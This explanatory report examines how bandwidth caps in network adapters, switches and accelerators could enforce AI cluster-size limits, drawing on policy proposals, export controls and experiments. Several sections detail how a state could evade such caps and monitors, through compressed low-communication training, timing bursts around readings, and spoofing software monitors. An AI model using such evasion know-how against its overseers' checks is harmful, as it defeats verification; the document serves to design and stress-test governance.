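# Network switches and adapters as enforcement points for AI cluster-size limits

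## Cluster-size limits and how an AI cluster is wired

A cluster-size limit is a rule that caps how many AI accelerators may share fast links. An accelerator is a chip designed for AI calculation, such as a data-centre GPU or one of Google's TPUs, and a cluster is a group of accelerators wired together to work on one job. The rule restricts how many accelerators can act as one machine, but not how many a country or company may own. No such limit appears to be in force anywhere, though there are policy proposals, some calculations and a few small prototypes.

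*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how two governments, such as those of the United States and China, could check that the other's known data centres are not carrying out a large training run. It uses the size of a run as a rough proxy for the danger of the resulting model. Large training runs use thousands of accelerators. Inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, needs far fewer: about ten to hold one of the best models of 2024 in memory, and perhaps 128 to run it efficiently. A limit of around a hundred accelerators per cluster would therefore severely restrict large training runs but leave text services running. Inspectors could check it without seeing the algorithms, the data or the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

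### Why a rule about number becomes a rule about bandwidth

The amount of data that can pass between two groups of chips each second determines whether they can train as one machine. Counting the accelerators in a building does not show how many of them work together, and banning all connections would be useless because almost every data centre is already connected to every other over the internet.

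In the common arrangement called data parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a share of the data. Each group computes gradients, one correction for every parameter, and a large model has hundreds of billions of parameters. All the groups must average their gradients before the next step begins. Over fast links, this exchange takes a few seconds at most. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a step takes about six seconds to compute, so an exchange that takes a minute slows training roughly tenfold. If the link is slower still, an extra group adds almost no training speed. Inference sends only tokens, the fragments of text that go into and come out of a model. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this is more than a million times less data for the same group of chips.

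The enforceable form of the rule sets two limits. The first is on the size of a pod, a group of accelerators that may have fast links among themselves but only slow links to anything outside. The second, the interconnect limit, caps the data rate across the pod's boundary. As an illustration, Scher and Thiergart suggest pods of 128 accelerators and a boundary rate of 1 Mb/s, whereas ordinary data-centre links run at 400 Gb/s. Such a cap makes joint training across pods very slow (they aim for a hundredfold delay) but not impossible, and methods that exchange updates rarely or in compressed form reduce the delay.

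Scher and Thiergart took the idea from a 2024 RAND proposal for a "fixed set", in which the manufacturer builds chips to communicate fast only within a small predetermined group. Their version puts the cap in the networking equipment so that it can apply to chips already in use. Where the cap sits matters because equipment at different points in the cluster carries different traffic, and some of it is easier for the owner to replace.

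### Networking in earlier legal definitions

American policy has already used networking speed to define a cluster. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to collect reports on any cluster whose machines were in a single datacenter, were connected by networking of over 100 Gbit/s, and could together in theory perform 10^20 operations a second for training AI. The connection could be transitive, so if machine A had a fast link to B, and B had one to C, then A and C belonged to the same cluster even with no cable between them.

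One Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the threshold equals about 100,000 chips. In September 2024 the department proposed raising the networking figure to 300 Gbit/s and dropping the single-datacenter condition (Federal Register, 2024). Dropping that condition would have brought in clusters spread over several sites. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above its reporting thresholds for models or clusters. A later order revoked Order 14110 in January 2025 (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

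Both texts called for reports but set no caps. A more restrictive draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), covers any set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as networked if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines have a combined bandwidth of more than 25 Gbit/s, or if someone has connected them to perform workloads together.

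None of these speeds would work as a cap. The executive order's 100 Gbit/s is 100,000 times the boundary rate that Scher and Thiergart suggest, and 25 Gbit/s is 25,000 times that rate. An operator could keep its links just under either figure and still have plenty of bandwidth for joint training. The draft treaty's clause about working together formally covers such links, but to apply it a verifier would have to find out what the chips are doing. The main attraction of a bandwidth rule is that it spares the verifier that task.

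*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tabulates the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include bandwidth or latency restrictions, compared with seven that include on-site inspectors and four that include kill-switches. A mark in the table means only that a proposal contains at least one measure of that kind, so the count does not show how many proposals would put these restrictions in network equipment and how many in the chip.

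### The path of one block of data

An AI cluster has two networks for traffic between accelerators. The scale-up network connects the accelerators within a server or rack with very fast links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, so that they behave almost like one large chip. The scale-out network connects servers and racks to one another using Ethernet or its rival, InfiniBand.

AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) describes Helios, a rack-sized system in which 72 accelerators share a scale-up network with a total capacity of 260 TB/s, or about 29 Tb/s for each. Any accelerator can reach any other in the rack through a single switch. Training software commonly uses these links to add up gradients within the rack before sending them to other racks, so that less data has to leave the rack.

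Data leaving the scale-up network goes through a network adapter, or NIC, which connects a server or an accelerator to the scale-out network. The adapter fetches the data from memory, cuts it into packets and puts an address on each. AMD lists up to 2.4 Tb/s of scale-out bandwidth per accelerator. That is a twelfth of the scale-up rate, or a sixth if the 260 TB/s scale-up total counts both directions, as makers' totals often do.

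An optical transceiver, a finger-sized module that plugs into a port, then turns the electrical signals into light. A fibre carries the light to a second transceiver, which turns it back into electrical signals at the port of a switch. The switch reads the address on each packet and forwards it through another port. The number of ports on a switch is its radix. A switch cabled to the servers is a leaf switch. If the receiving accelerator connects to the same leaf switch, the block passes through only that switch. Otherwise the block goes to a spine switch, which only joins leaf switches, and then to a second leaf. Every optical link has a transceiver at both ends. At the far end, another adapter writes the block into the receiving accelerator's memory.

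Speeds have risen quickly. Cisco (2025) describes clusters in its own data centres, made of servers with eight Nvidia H100 or H200 accelerators each. The newer AMD figures are several times higher than Cisco's at each scale-out step.

| Part | Cisco's clusters, 2025 | AMD's Helios, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in one scale-up group | 8 (one server) | 72 (one rack) |
| Scale-out rate per accelerator | 400 Gb/s | up to 2.4 Tb/s |
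| Optical transceiver | 400 Gb/s, reaching 500 m | 1.6 Tb/s |
| Switch | 64 ports of 400 Gb/s | 64 ports of 1.6 Tb/s |

The transceiver and switch figures for Helios come from AMD's cost comparison for a network of 32,000 accelerators. Figures for large sites in use today fall between those in the two columns. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), an operator's account of a 150 MW site, projects how much a cluster gains from 800 Gb/s per accelerator instead of 400 Gb/s. It also lists inadequate network bandwidth among the causes of stalls in distributed training, which an interconnect limit would produce deliberately.

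Within each group of 256 accelerators, the Cisco design connects port 1 of every server to the first leaf switch, port 2 to the second, and so on. Jobs in this design fit within one group, so most of the traffic between accelerators never reaches a spine switch, and a cap enforced only in the spine switches would miss that traffic.

Accelerators can also send data out of a server by more than one route. Besides its eight 400 Gb/s ports, each of Cisco's servers has four 100 Gb/s ports, two for storage and two for the front-end network, which brings in users and data. There is also a separate management network. For the front end, AMD sells a data processing unit, which is a network adapter with its own processors and software that can run separately from the host server. In a pod of 128 accelerators, or sixteen servers, the storage and front-end ports alone could carry 6.4 Tb/s. Gradients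 can travel through these ports like any other data, so an interconnect limit has to apply to all routes out of the pod combined.

### How large scale-up groups have become

A cap enforced in adapters or scale-out switches does not affect traffic that stays on the scale-up network, so it cannot limit a cluster to less than the size of one scale-up group.

A Helios rack has 72 accelerators, so it fits inside a pod of 128, but a full pod needs more than one rack. Some of the fast traffic permitted within the pod must then cross the scale-out network, so the same adapters have to run at full speed for traffic inside the pod and much more slowly for traffic beyond it.

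Other makers have built much larger systems. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, on the market since 2025, joins 384 processors, three times the pod size that Scher and Thiergart suggest. Google announced in the same year that its Ironwood TPU would connect up to 9,216 chips over Google's own links, in systems that it uses itself and rents to customers. A 128-accelerator limit in the adapters would barely restrict such a system, because thousands of chips could train together without sending their gradients through an adapter. The limit would also have to cover the scale-up links.

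### An example site and its owner

A hypothetical site with 16,384 accelerators, each with one network adapter, makes the possible placements easier to compare. Its owner has declared the accelerators as 128 pods of 128. The pod size follows Scher and Thiergart, who took it from the layout Meta used for most of the pre-training of Llama 3.1 405B. One adapter per accelerator is a simplification, since AMD's modeling uses two or three for each of its own accelerators. If the accelerators were H100s, the whole site would have about a sixth of the computing power in the executive order's threshold, and a single pod would be eight times the size at which the draft treaty begins to apply.

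The owner is a state. It is called the prover because it must show that it complies, and the party that checks is called the verifier. The state controls the building, the staff and all the software, including the settings of every switch. It can replace parts at night and edit logs. Scher and Thiergart assume an adversary of this kind, with large resources and a wish to keep any violation covert. Ansari separates commercial, non-state and state adversaries, a distinction that matters in practice. For example, AMD offers a feature called vPods that uses software to divide a rack's accelerators into separate groups. A record of those settings might be decent evidence of compliance from a company that fears a fine, but it is very weak evidence from a state whose own administrators can change the settings with a command.

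No device is likely to withstand attack by a state's laboratories forever. Ansari argues that governance hardware should follow the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections and aim for tamper evidence, which shows afterwards that someone opened or altered a device. This seems the right standard for an agreement that relies on detection, provided inspectors check the device before a covert training run has finished.

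Each placement can then be judged on coverage, tamper resistance and supply. Coverage is the share of the traffic leaving a pod that must pass through the device. It also matters for network taps, which copy traffic from a link for later checking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes taps on the links between individual chips from taps on adapters and switches, and cautions that lower visibility farther from the chips may limit the value of the second kind. Tamper resistance is how hard it is for an owner with unlimited physical access to alter or replace the device without leaving a trace. Supply covers who makes the device, how many a site needs, and whether the parties to an agreement could track them or stop the prover from obtaining uncapped ones.

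The device must disclose enough for the verifier to be confident that the cap holds, but the prover will refuse any disclosure that exposes its models or its customers' data. Encryption eases this conflict more for a cap than for a tap, because a device that only limits or counts bits per second doesn't need to read them. If traffic between accelerators were encrypted, a tap would have little to check unless the prover released some of its keys.

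## How low the bandwidth cap must be

A cap on traffic between pods has to leave enough bandwidth for inference and too little for joint training. Scher and Thiergart estimate how much bandwidth each needs for one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and pick a cap between the two. Their figures mix bits, the usual unit for network speeds (Mb/s, Gb/s), with bytes, the usual unit for data volumes (MB, GB). A byte is eight bits.

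### The calculation for Llama 3.1 405B

The model has 405 billion parameters, and the gradient for each takes up 16 bits. At every training step, a pod of 128 H100s sends out its gradients and receives the average across all pods, which comes to about 812 GB in each direction. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so the pod needs 131 GB/s each way to avoid waiting for the network.

For inference, the pod has to receive prompts and send answers. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. Meta reported that 16 accelerators could read about 5,000 prompt tokens a second. At that rate, a pod of 128 would read 40,000 tokens a second, which requires 85 KB/s of incoming bandwidth. It would write answers more slowly and need about 17 KB/s to send them. The training figure is about 1.5 million times the 85 KB/s needed for prompts.

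A state that wanted to cheat would use low-communication training, in which pods of accelerators exchange updates rarely or in compressed form. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each pod starts from the same copy of the model and trains alone on its own data for a set number of steps, called inner steps. It then sends only the change in its parameters since the start. A second optimizer averages the changes from all the pods and applies the result to the shared model, and every pod starts again from the updated model. With 100 inner steps, the pods exchange data a hundredth as often as they would if they did so after every step.

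Scher and Thiergart allow for 100 times fewer exchanges and 100 times less data in each. The first factor comes from DiLoCo experiments on small models, where training worked well with 500 inner steps between exchanges at 150 million parameters and slightly less well with 125 steps at 1.1 billion. The second comes from a method that compressed gradients 117-fold during fine-tuning. Nobody had shown that the two savings multiply on a large model, and Scher and Thiergart call the adjustment a large source of error. With the adjustment, the traffic is 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s.

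The suggested cap of 1 Mb/s equals 125 KB/s in each direction, which is about one and a half times what inference needs and a hundredth of what low-communication training needs. Ordinary office Ethernet is a thousand times faster than the cap.

The effect of a hundredfold slowdown depends on how many pods train together. If all 128 pods at the example site trained together, each running 105 times slower than it would alone, the whole site would make about as much progress as 1.2 pods running freely, so the owner would gain almost nothing by joining them. A site with 1,280 pods would make about as much progress as twelve free pods, so sites with more pods need a lower cap.

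The size of the pod matters too. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the rate that a pod needs is:

rate = (bytes sent per parameter × operations per second in the pod) ÷ (6 × tokens processed between exchanges)

The bandwidth an evader needs does not depend on the number of parameters, because a larger model has larger updates to send but each step takes proportionally longer. It depends on the three things an evader can change: how far it compresses the updates, how long it trains between exchanges, and how much computing power each pod has. A pod of 16 accelerators needs only an eighth of the bandwidth of a pod of 128, so a cap that works for large pods may be too generous for small ones.

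### Loading a model under the cap

Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod at 125 KB/s would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest occasional high-speed windows, perhaps one every 48 hours, using equipment that physically switches between two speeds.

Gradients could pass through such a window as easily as a model. But a pod would complete about 28,000 training steps between windows, far more than the 500 or so at which tests of DiLoCo found only a small loss of quality. Training that relied on the windows alone would probably go badly, although this extrapolates from much shorter gaps. Opening the window only for inbound traffic would be safer, because loading a model needs no fast outbound link, whereas a pod in joint training has to send its updates out.

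*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) lists other remedies. The verifier could limit the total volume over a longer period, or permit rare bursts. It could also run a trusted server that receives the model, confirms that the agreement allows it, and then passes it to the pod. The server would give the best protection against disguised gradients, but the prover would have to trust a machine that holds its weights.

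### A test on four accelerators

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested the idea on real AI workloads, under Scher's supervision. They connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 accelerators, over a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link and recorded the traffic between them.

Ordinary training averaged 2 to 3 GB/s, both for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and for a smaller mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Text inference with a 70-billion-parameter Llama averaged about 10 KB/s. The pair had worried that images and video might exceed the cap. Generating one 1024×1024 image every two seconds peaked near 700 KB/s. Video needed less, because each clip takes so long to compute that the bursts are far apart. They concluded that a cap of 1 MB/s would suit their setup, which is eight times the rate that Scher and Thiergart suggest.

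They then tried to evade detection by training the 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, using 500 inner steps between exchanges. Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The traffic was still easy to detect because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB/s, and the alarm was set at 1 MB/s.

A cap has to slow training as well as reveal it. As a rough check, the ordinary run's 10 TB would take about an hour and a half to transfer at 2 GB/s, but almost four months under a hard limit of 1 MB/s. DiLoCo's 100 GB would take about 28 hours under the same limit, which would inconvenience an evader but not hinder them much.

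This was basic DiLoCo, and an evader could add compression. The best compression demonstrated so far on a large model would cut the 100 GB to about 1 GB. A 1 MB/s link would carry that in roughly 15 minutes, so the cap would barely slow the run. Nobody appears to have combined such strong compression with 500 inner steps, so the quality of the resulting model is uncertain. The traffic is also low in large part because two A100s compute slowly and so exchange little data in a given time. By the formula above, a pod of 128 H100s using the same method would need about 200 times as much bandwidth.

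The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training and ordinary inference produce very different network traffic. It is much weaker evidence about production clusters, which use dozens or hundreds of accelerators for one model and split the work in more complicated ways. The monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, so short bursts were averaged out, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that an adversary could time its exchanges around the readings. They added a second alarm for more than 2 GB in an hour. A hard limit wouldn't have this weakness, because it restricts the traffic whether or not anyone is measuring. The more serious problem is that the monitor was software on the prover's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable", and it watched only the main Ethernet adapter and the connections inside each server.

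### Newer inference traffic

In the same work, Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume a throughput of up to about 10,000 tokens per second per accelerator for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per token, a node of 72 accelerators would need 1.4 MB/s. That is above their own cap of 1 MB/s and eleven times the 125 KB/s cap from Scher and Thiergart, who assumed only about 300 tokens per second per accelerator.

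| Traffic or cap | Accelerators in the pod | Rate in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B, ordinary training | 128 | 131 GB/s |
| Llama 405B, low-communication training | 128 | 13.1 MB/s |
| DeepSeek-R1 inference | 72 | 1.4 MB/s |
| Cap proposed by Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 in the test | 1 MB/s |
| Image generation in their test, at peak | 2 | 0.7 MB/s |
| Cap suggested by Scher and Thiergart | 128 | 0.125 MB/s |
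| Llama 405B inference | 128 | 0.085 MB/s |
| Text inference in the test | 2 | 0.01 MB/s |

The higher throughput removes most of the margin. Ordinary training of DeepSeek-R1, at ten seconds per step, would need about 134 GB/s each way. Assuming the same 10,000-fold reduction from low-communication training, the requirement falls to 13.4 MB/s, less than ten times the inference rate. A cap high enough for this inference would slow the training about tenfold, but Scher and Thiergart wanted a hundredfold slowdown. At the example site, the 128 pods could then train together about as fast as a dozen uncapped pods, or roughly 1,500 accelerators.

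Compressing the tokens would make up some of the difference. Scher and Thiergart think that less than one bit per token is probably possible, though this looks optimistic for unfamiliar text. At one bit, the 72-accelerator node would need only 90 KB/s, which is below the lower cap. They also suggest giving smaller pods to operators who want higher throughput. Without token compression, however, 125 KB/s would serve only about six accelerators at this speed, too few to run a model of this size well. Operators could also accept slower inference and lose some capacity to comply with the agreement.

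Separate limits for each direction would also help. Most of a text service's traffic is usually incoming prompts, so the outward limit can be several times lower than the inward one without harming the service. The lower outward limit would constrain training, which needs to send large updates outward.

### Low-communication training since 2024

Scher and Thiergart's allowance was a guess in 2024, and it can now be tested against better evidence. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. The model scored about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B on several standard tests, though worse on others, and was trained on about half as much text.

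The project used SparseLoCo, a version of DiLoCo with compressed updates, presented in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). After 30 inner steps, each participant divides its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. The participant stores whatever it leaves out and adds it to the next update, so small changes accumulate until they are large enough to send. The compressed update averages 0.22 bits per parameter, 146 times smaller than an update in 32-bit numbers and 73 times smaller than one in the 16-bit numbers that Scher and Thiergart assume.

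Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, over links that Lidin and colleagues put at 500 Mb/s down and 110 Mb/s up. These figures are not quite consistent, because an update of this kind is about 2 GB and would take over two minutes to upload at 110 Mb/s. If a pod of 128 H100s used the same compression and processed as many tokens between exchanges, it would have to send about 20 MB/s, which is close to Scher and Thiergart's guess of 13.1 MB/s. A 1 Mb/s cap would slow such a pod about 160-fold.

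Google's recent work makes the traffic less conspicuous. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at every step while training continues. The large bursts that revealed the DiLoCo run on the four A100s become a steady flow. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, so a slow or broken group doesn't delay the others. The method used about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training and matched its quality on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. That bandwidth is thousands of times the lower cap, but the engineers had no reason to use less.

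A verifier who looks for bursts will therefore miss a competent evader, and only a limit on the rate or total volume of traffic is likely to work. Without compression, pipeline-parallel training, which puts successive layers of the model in different pods, is closer to inference in its traffic than ordinary training is. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it produces at least 1,000 times as much traffic as inference, and their figures for Llama give about 30,000 times, compared with 1.5 million times for ordinary training. With compression, *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports keeping accelerators over 97% busy on links of 100 Mb/s to 1 Gb/s.

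Low-communication training uses compute less efficiently than training in a single cluster. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one group of accelerators to eight hurts the result about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 128 pods would need about two and a half times as much compute as a single cluster for the same result, which a state could afford. Epoch AI thought frontier-scale training with these methods was technically feasible, although the largest such runs it had found used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models.

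### What lower bandwidth costs an evader

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates the cost of evasion. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as did Scher and Thiergart when they made their proposal. His simulator models a developer who has about two years to complete a training run and splits it among hidden sites. Each site has the computing power of 16 H100s or less, just under the threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. The simulator multiplies the raw computing power by penalties for infrequent exchanges, for compression, and for the drift between copies of a model when many sites train separately, which is usually the largest penalty.

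For a run of 10^25 operations, about a quarter of what Llama 3.1 405B took, the hardware would cost $12.9 million if each site had a 1 Gb/s connection. It would cost $30.7 million at 100 Mb/s, roughly three times the cost of a single cluster, and $119 million at 30 Mb/s. At 10 Mb/s, the lowest bandwidth in the simulator's table, the run would need 3,082 sites and $2.8 billion of hardware. A smaller group of accelerators needs less bandwidth, so 10 Mb/s for a site of 16 is comparable to about 80 Mb/s for a pod of 128. Both caps are well below 80 Mb/s.

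The exact penalties deserve little weight because Rahman fitted them to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated by up to 300 times in size and 250 times in the number of copies. The steep rise in penalties at low speeds is more useful than any single figure, because it suggests that a cap has little effect until it is quite strict.

Rahman himself considers bandwidth caps ineffective because the operator of a hidden site can buy a household internet connection and go unnoticed among millions of other customers. A cap in the equipment of a declared data centre avoids that problem but does nothing about accelerators the verifier has never found. MIRI set the 25 Gbit/s figure in its draft treaty above the speed of almost any home connection so that ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. After the simulation, MIRI added a second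 test to the draft, as *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) explains. A group of chips with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory now counts as a covered cluster even if its computing power is below the threshold. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles an evader's costs and forces it to use five times as many sites.

### Reinforcement learning and small updates

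All these calculations assume pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text and every parameter changes at every step. Developers now put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and the attempts leave the pod as tokens, so a cap designed to permit inference also permits this part of reinforcement learning.

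Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained in this way with over 800 scattered nodes. The machines that generated the attempts used four times as much computing power as those that updated the model. With that ratio, one pod could compute the updates, using its own fast links, while four others generated attempts. The run would occupy 640 accelerators under a rule that limits each pod to 128. As inference takes a larger share of the computing, more pods can usefully take part.

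The evader still has to send the updated model back to the pods that generate the attempts. These pods can use a version a few steps old, but not one that takes 75 days to arrive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) mostly solves this problem because it trains only a small set of added weights. If these amounted to a thousandth of Llama 3.1 405B's parameters, they would take up about 810 MB and cross a 1 Mb/s link in under two hours.

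Sarbakysh and Moskvin name both methods as exceptions and leave the analysis to later work. Scher and Thiergart foresaw a similar problem with synthetic data, where most of the cost of training might go into generating the training text. No bandwidth cap would solve this, because a permitted service produces the same traffic. A cap can still prevent the owner from pre-training a large new model across many pods. If the agreement is also meant to stop further training of existing models, the verifier needs some other evidence of what the pods are doing.

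### Upload limits that protect model weights

AI companies already use a related security measure, a limit on outgoing data. A large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, while its answers take up very little, so the limit can delay theft of the weights without disrupting service to customers. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt set out the idea in 2024, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic includes such egress limits in its ASL-3 protections, a set of safeguards for its more dangerous models.

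Bandwidth limits meant to prevent the theft of model weights usually apply to a whole data centre and only to outgoing traffic, whereas a cluster-size limit applies in both directions at every pod. Limits against theft also have to cause a longer delay. Scher and Thiergart point out that ten hours for each exchange of gradients might be enough to discourage joint training, but a limit that lets a thief copy the weights in ten hours has not prevented the theft. If all 128 pods at the example site were sending answers at 17 KB/s, the site's connection would have to carry 2.2 MB/s. At that rate, a thief could copy Llama 3.1 405B in about four days, or in six and a half hours after compressing it to one bit per parameter. Preliminary work cited by Scher and Thiergart suggests such compression is feasible, since a thief can repair some of the damage by retraining the model afterwards.

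Anthropic's controls show that a developer will accept a limit on its own outgoing data, but Anthropic sets and operates them itself and has no reason to defeat them, whereas the prover in an agreement does. The prover would also want to keep its weights from foreign spies, which may make a strict limit on outgoing data easier to negotiate than one on incoming data.

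## Limits built into the accelerator

Data leaving an accelerator passes through the accelerator's own ports first, so a cap at those ports can cover both scale-up links and the scale-out network, even in systems as large as Google's. No network device covers as much, so the chip is the baseline for judging the other placements. No accelerator on sale appears to have a cap that distinguishes chips inside a pod from chips outside it.

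### The fixed set

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed the fixed set with export policy in mind in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). Their aim, quoted in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), was to prevent "many consumer device-chips from being aggregated into a supercomputer". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents networking limits as a gentler alternative to denying access to chips, because a buyer could still use powerful chips in small groups. It adds that the limits could harm other kinds of computing.

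*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the manufacturer would assemble chips into a pod and authorise each one to connect only to the others in the pod. Every chip has a root of trust, a protected circuit that holds a secret key and checks that the firmware (the chip's built-in software) is genuine.

The chips at the two ends of a link have to authenticate each other before the link runs at full speed. O'Gara and colleagues suggest public-key cryptography for a closely related design. In the usual procedure, the first chip sends a random number, the second signs it with its secret key, and the first checks the signature against a list of the pod's public keys. The two then swap roles. Because the number is new each time, an impostor can't succeed by replaying an earlier exchange. In many systems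 a switch sits between the two accelerators. The signature then has to come from the far accelerator rather than the switch, because one switch can connect chips from several pods.

Chips in different pods can exchange data over the ordinary network, but only at the slow rate. If someone wires an outside chip into a pod's fast links, the pod's chips should detect it and stop working. They should also stop working if someone changes their firmware.

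Repairs are a problem for this design because chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators regularly swap them, and a pod with a permanent list of members shrinks with every failure. The manufacturer could add spares, but they would have to count towards the limit because the owner could use them too. Alternatively, a trusted body could sign a new list after each repair, but then anyone who obtained its signing key could enlarge any pod. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether this can be done securely.

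They also describe a looser design, the adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and a limit on how many other chips it may communicate with. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can change the limit. The chips check it periodically and drop connections if it has been lowered. Repairs are simpler because a replacement chip needs only a valid identity, but limiting each chip's connections does not by itself limit the size of the cluster.

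The slow rate for outside traffic has to be much lower than early proposals assumed. Ansari reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, asked for comments on limiting traffic outside an authorised pod to less than 1 GB/s. If that limit applied to each chip, a pod of 128 could send almost 128 GB/s. Ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B needs 131 GB/s, so the limit would have had almost no effect. Even if it applied to the whole pod, 1 GB/s would be about 76 times what low-communication training needs.

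Ansari rates networking limits built into the chip as speculative, the lowest of four grades, meaning nobody has shown a clear way to build them. The H100's NVLink already provides the fast links within a group, but nothing in the chip slows traffic to chips outside it. Ansari rates cluster-size limits in external infrastructure higher, as near-term, meaning they need engineering work but no basic research.

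### A ceiling on total link speed

A simpler variant caps the total speed of a chip's links, whatever is at the other end. It needs no identities, keys or lists of members. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats it as one form of the fixed set and suggests that firmware or dedicated circuits could enforce it. It also recommends using any such limit only alongside measures that track total computing over time, because training methods need less and less bandwidth.

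A plain bandwidth ceiling applies equally to traffic within a pod and traffic between pods. Chips that share a large model exchange intermediate results constantly, even for inference, so they need fast links to one another. Joint training across pods needs far less bandwidth, about 1 GB/s per chip for ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B. A ceiling below 1 GB/s would badly slow permitted work within a pod, while one high enough for that work would leave ample bandwidth for training across pods. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) similarly objects that any fixed limit on a whole chip is of little use if the owner is supposed to run frontier models at full speed.

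American export controls provide a precedent. From October 2022, a chip needed a licence for sale to China if it reached a set level of processing performance and had a total transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more across all its inputs and outputs, except those to memory. The rule also covered chips that someone could reprogram to reach that speed, so a maker could not avoid it with a removable software lock.

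Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that kept most of their processing power but had NVLink bandwidth reduced to 400 GB/s, from 600 and 900 GB/s respectively. The rule covered only chips that met both tests, so reducing the bandwidth was enough to avoid it. The A800 appeared about a month after the rule, which suggests that a manufacturer can quickly lower the maximum interconnect bandwidth of an existing design.

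The 600 GB/s ceiling did little to limit cluster size. If that figure counts both directions, it allows 300 GB/s each way, about 300 times each chip's share of the bandwidth that ordinary training needs between pods. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, sixteen times the number in a pod of 128.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the interconnect test from the main entry for AI chips, effective 16 November 2023, the National Law Review reported. The Bureau explained, as quoted by Export Compliance Daily, that chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The law firm Baker McKenzie says, more specifically, that the tests changed because buyers could use several smaller chips to match one restricted chip. The new rule therefore added a test for performance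 density, which is processing performance divided by chip area. It covers chips with a third of the processing performance that the 2022 rule required, if their performance density is high enough.

More recent policy has moved further from link speed. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced case-by-case review of sales to China for chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth, and gave Nvidia's H200 as an example. The H200's NVLink runs at 900 GB/s, counting both directions, according to *Understanding Multi-GPU Topologies Within a Single Host* (2026). That is 1.5 times the threshold in the 2022 rule.

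This history is good evidence against a uniform ceiling of hundreds of gigabytes per second but much weaker evidence against the fixed set, which would impose a far lower ceiling, and only on outside traffic. The Bureau was also deciding which chips China could buy, not how many chips an owner could connect.

### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

A fixed set needs protection from its owner and a component that checks identities and controls the links. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) is a general design for both. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes adding open-source, tamper-resistant mechanisms to accelerators so that several governments could verify and enforce agreed rules. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) had already sketched a hardened security module for all high-performance data-centre AI chips.

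Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, divide the design into a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small computer that measures what the accelerator does, checks the measurements against the rules, and signs a certificate if the accelerator has complied. It can monitor network traffic, memory contents, instructions, performance counters and power use. The checks run locally, so the owner can prove compliance without handing over its model or data.

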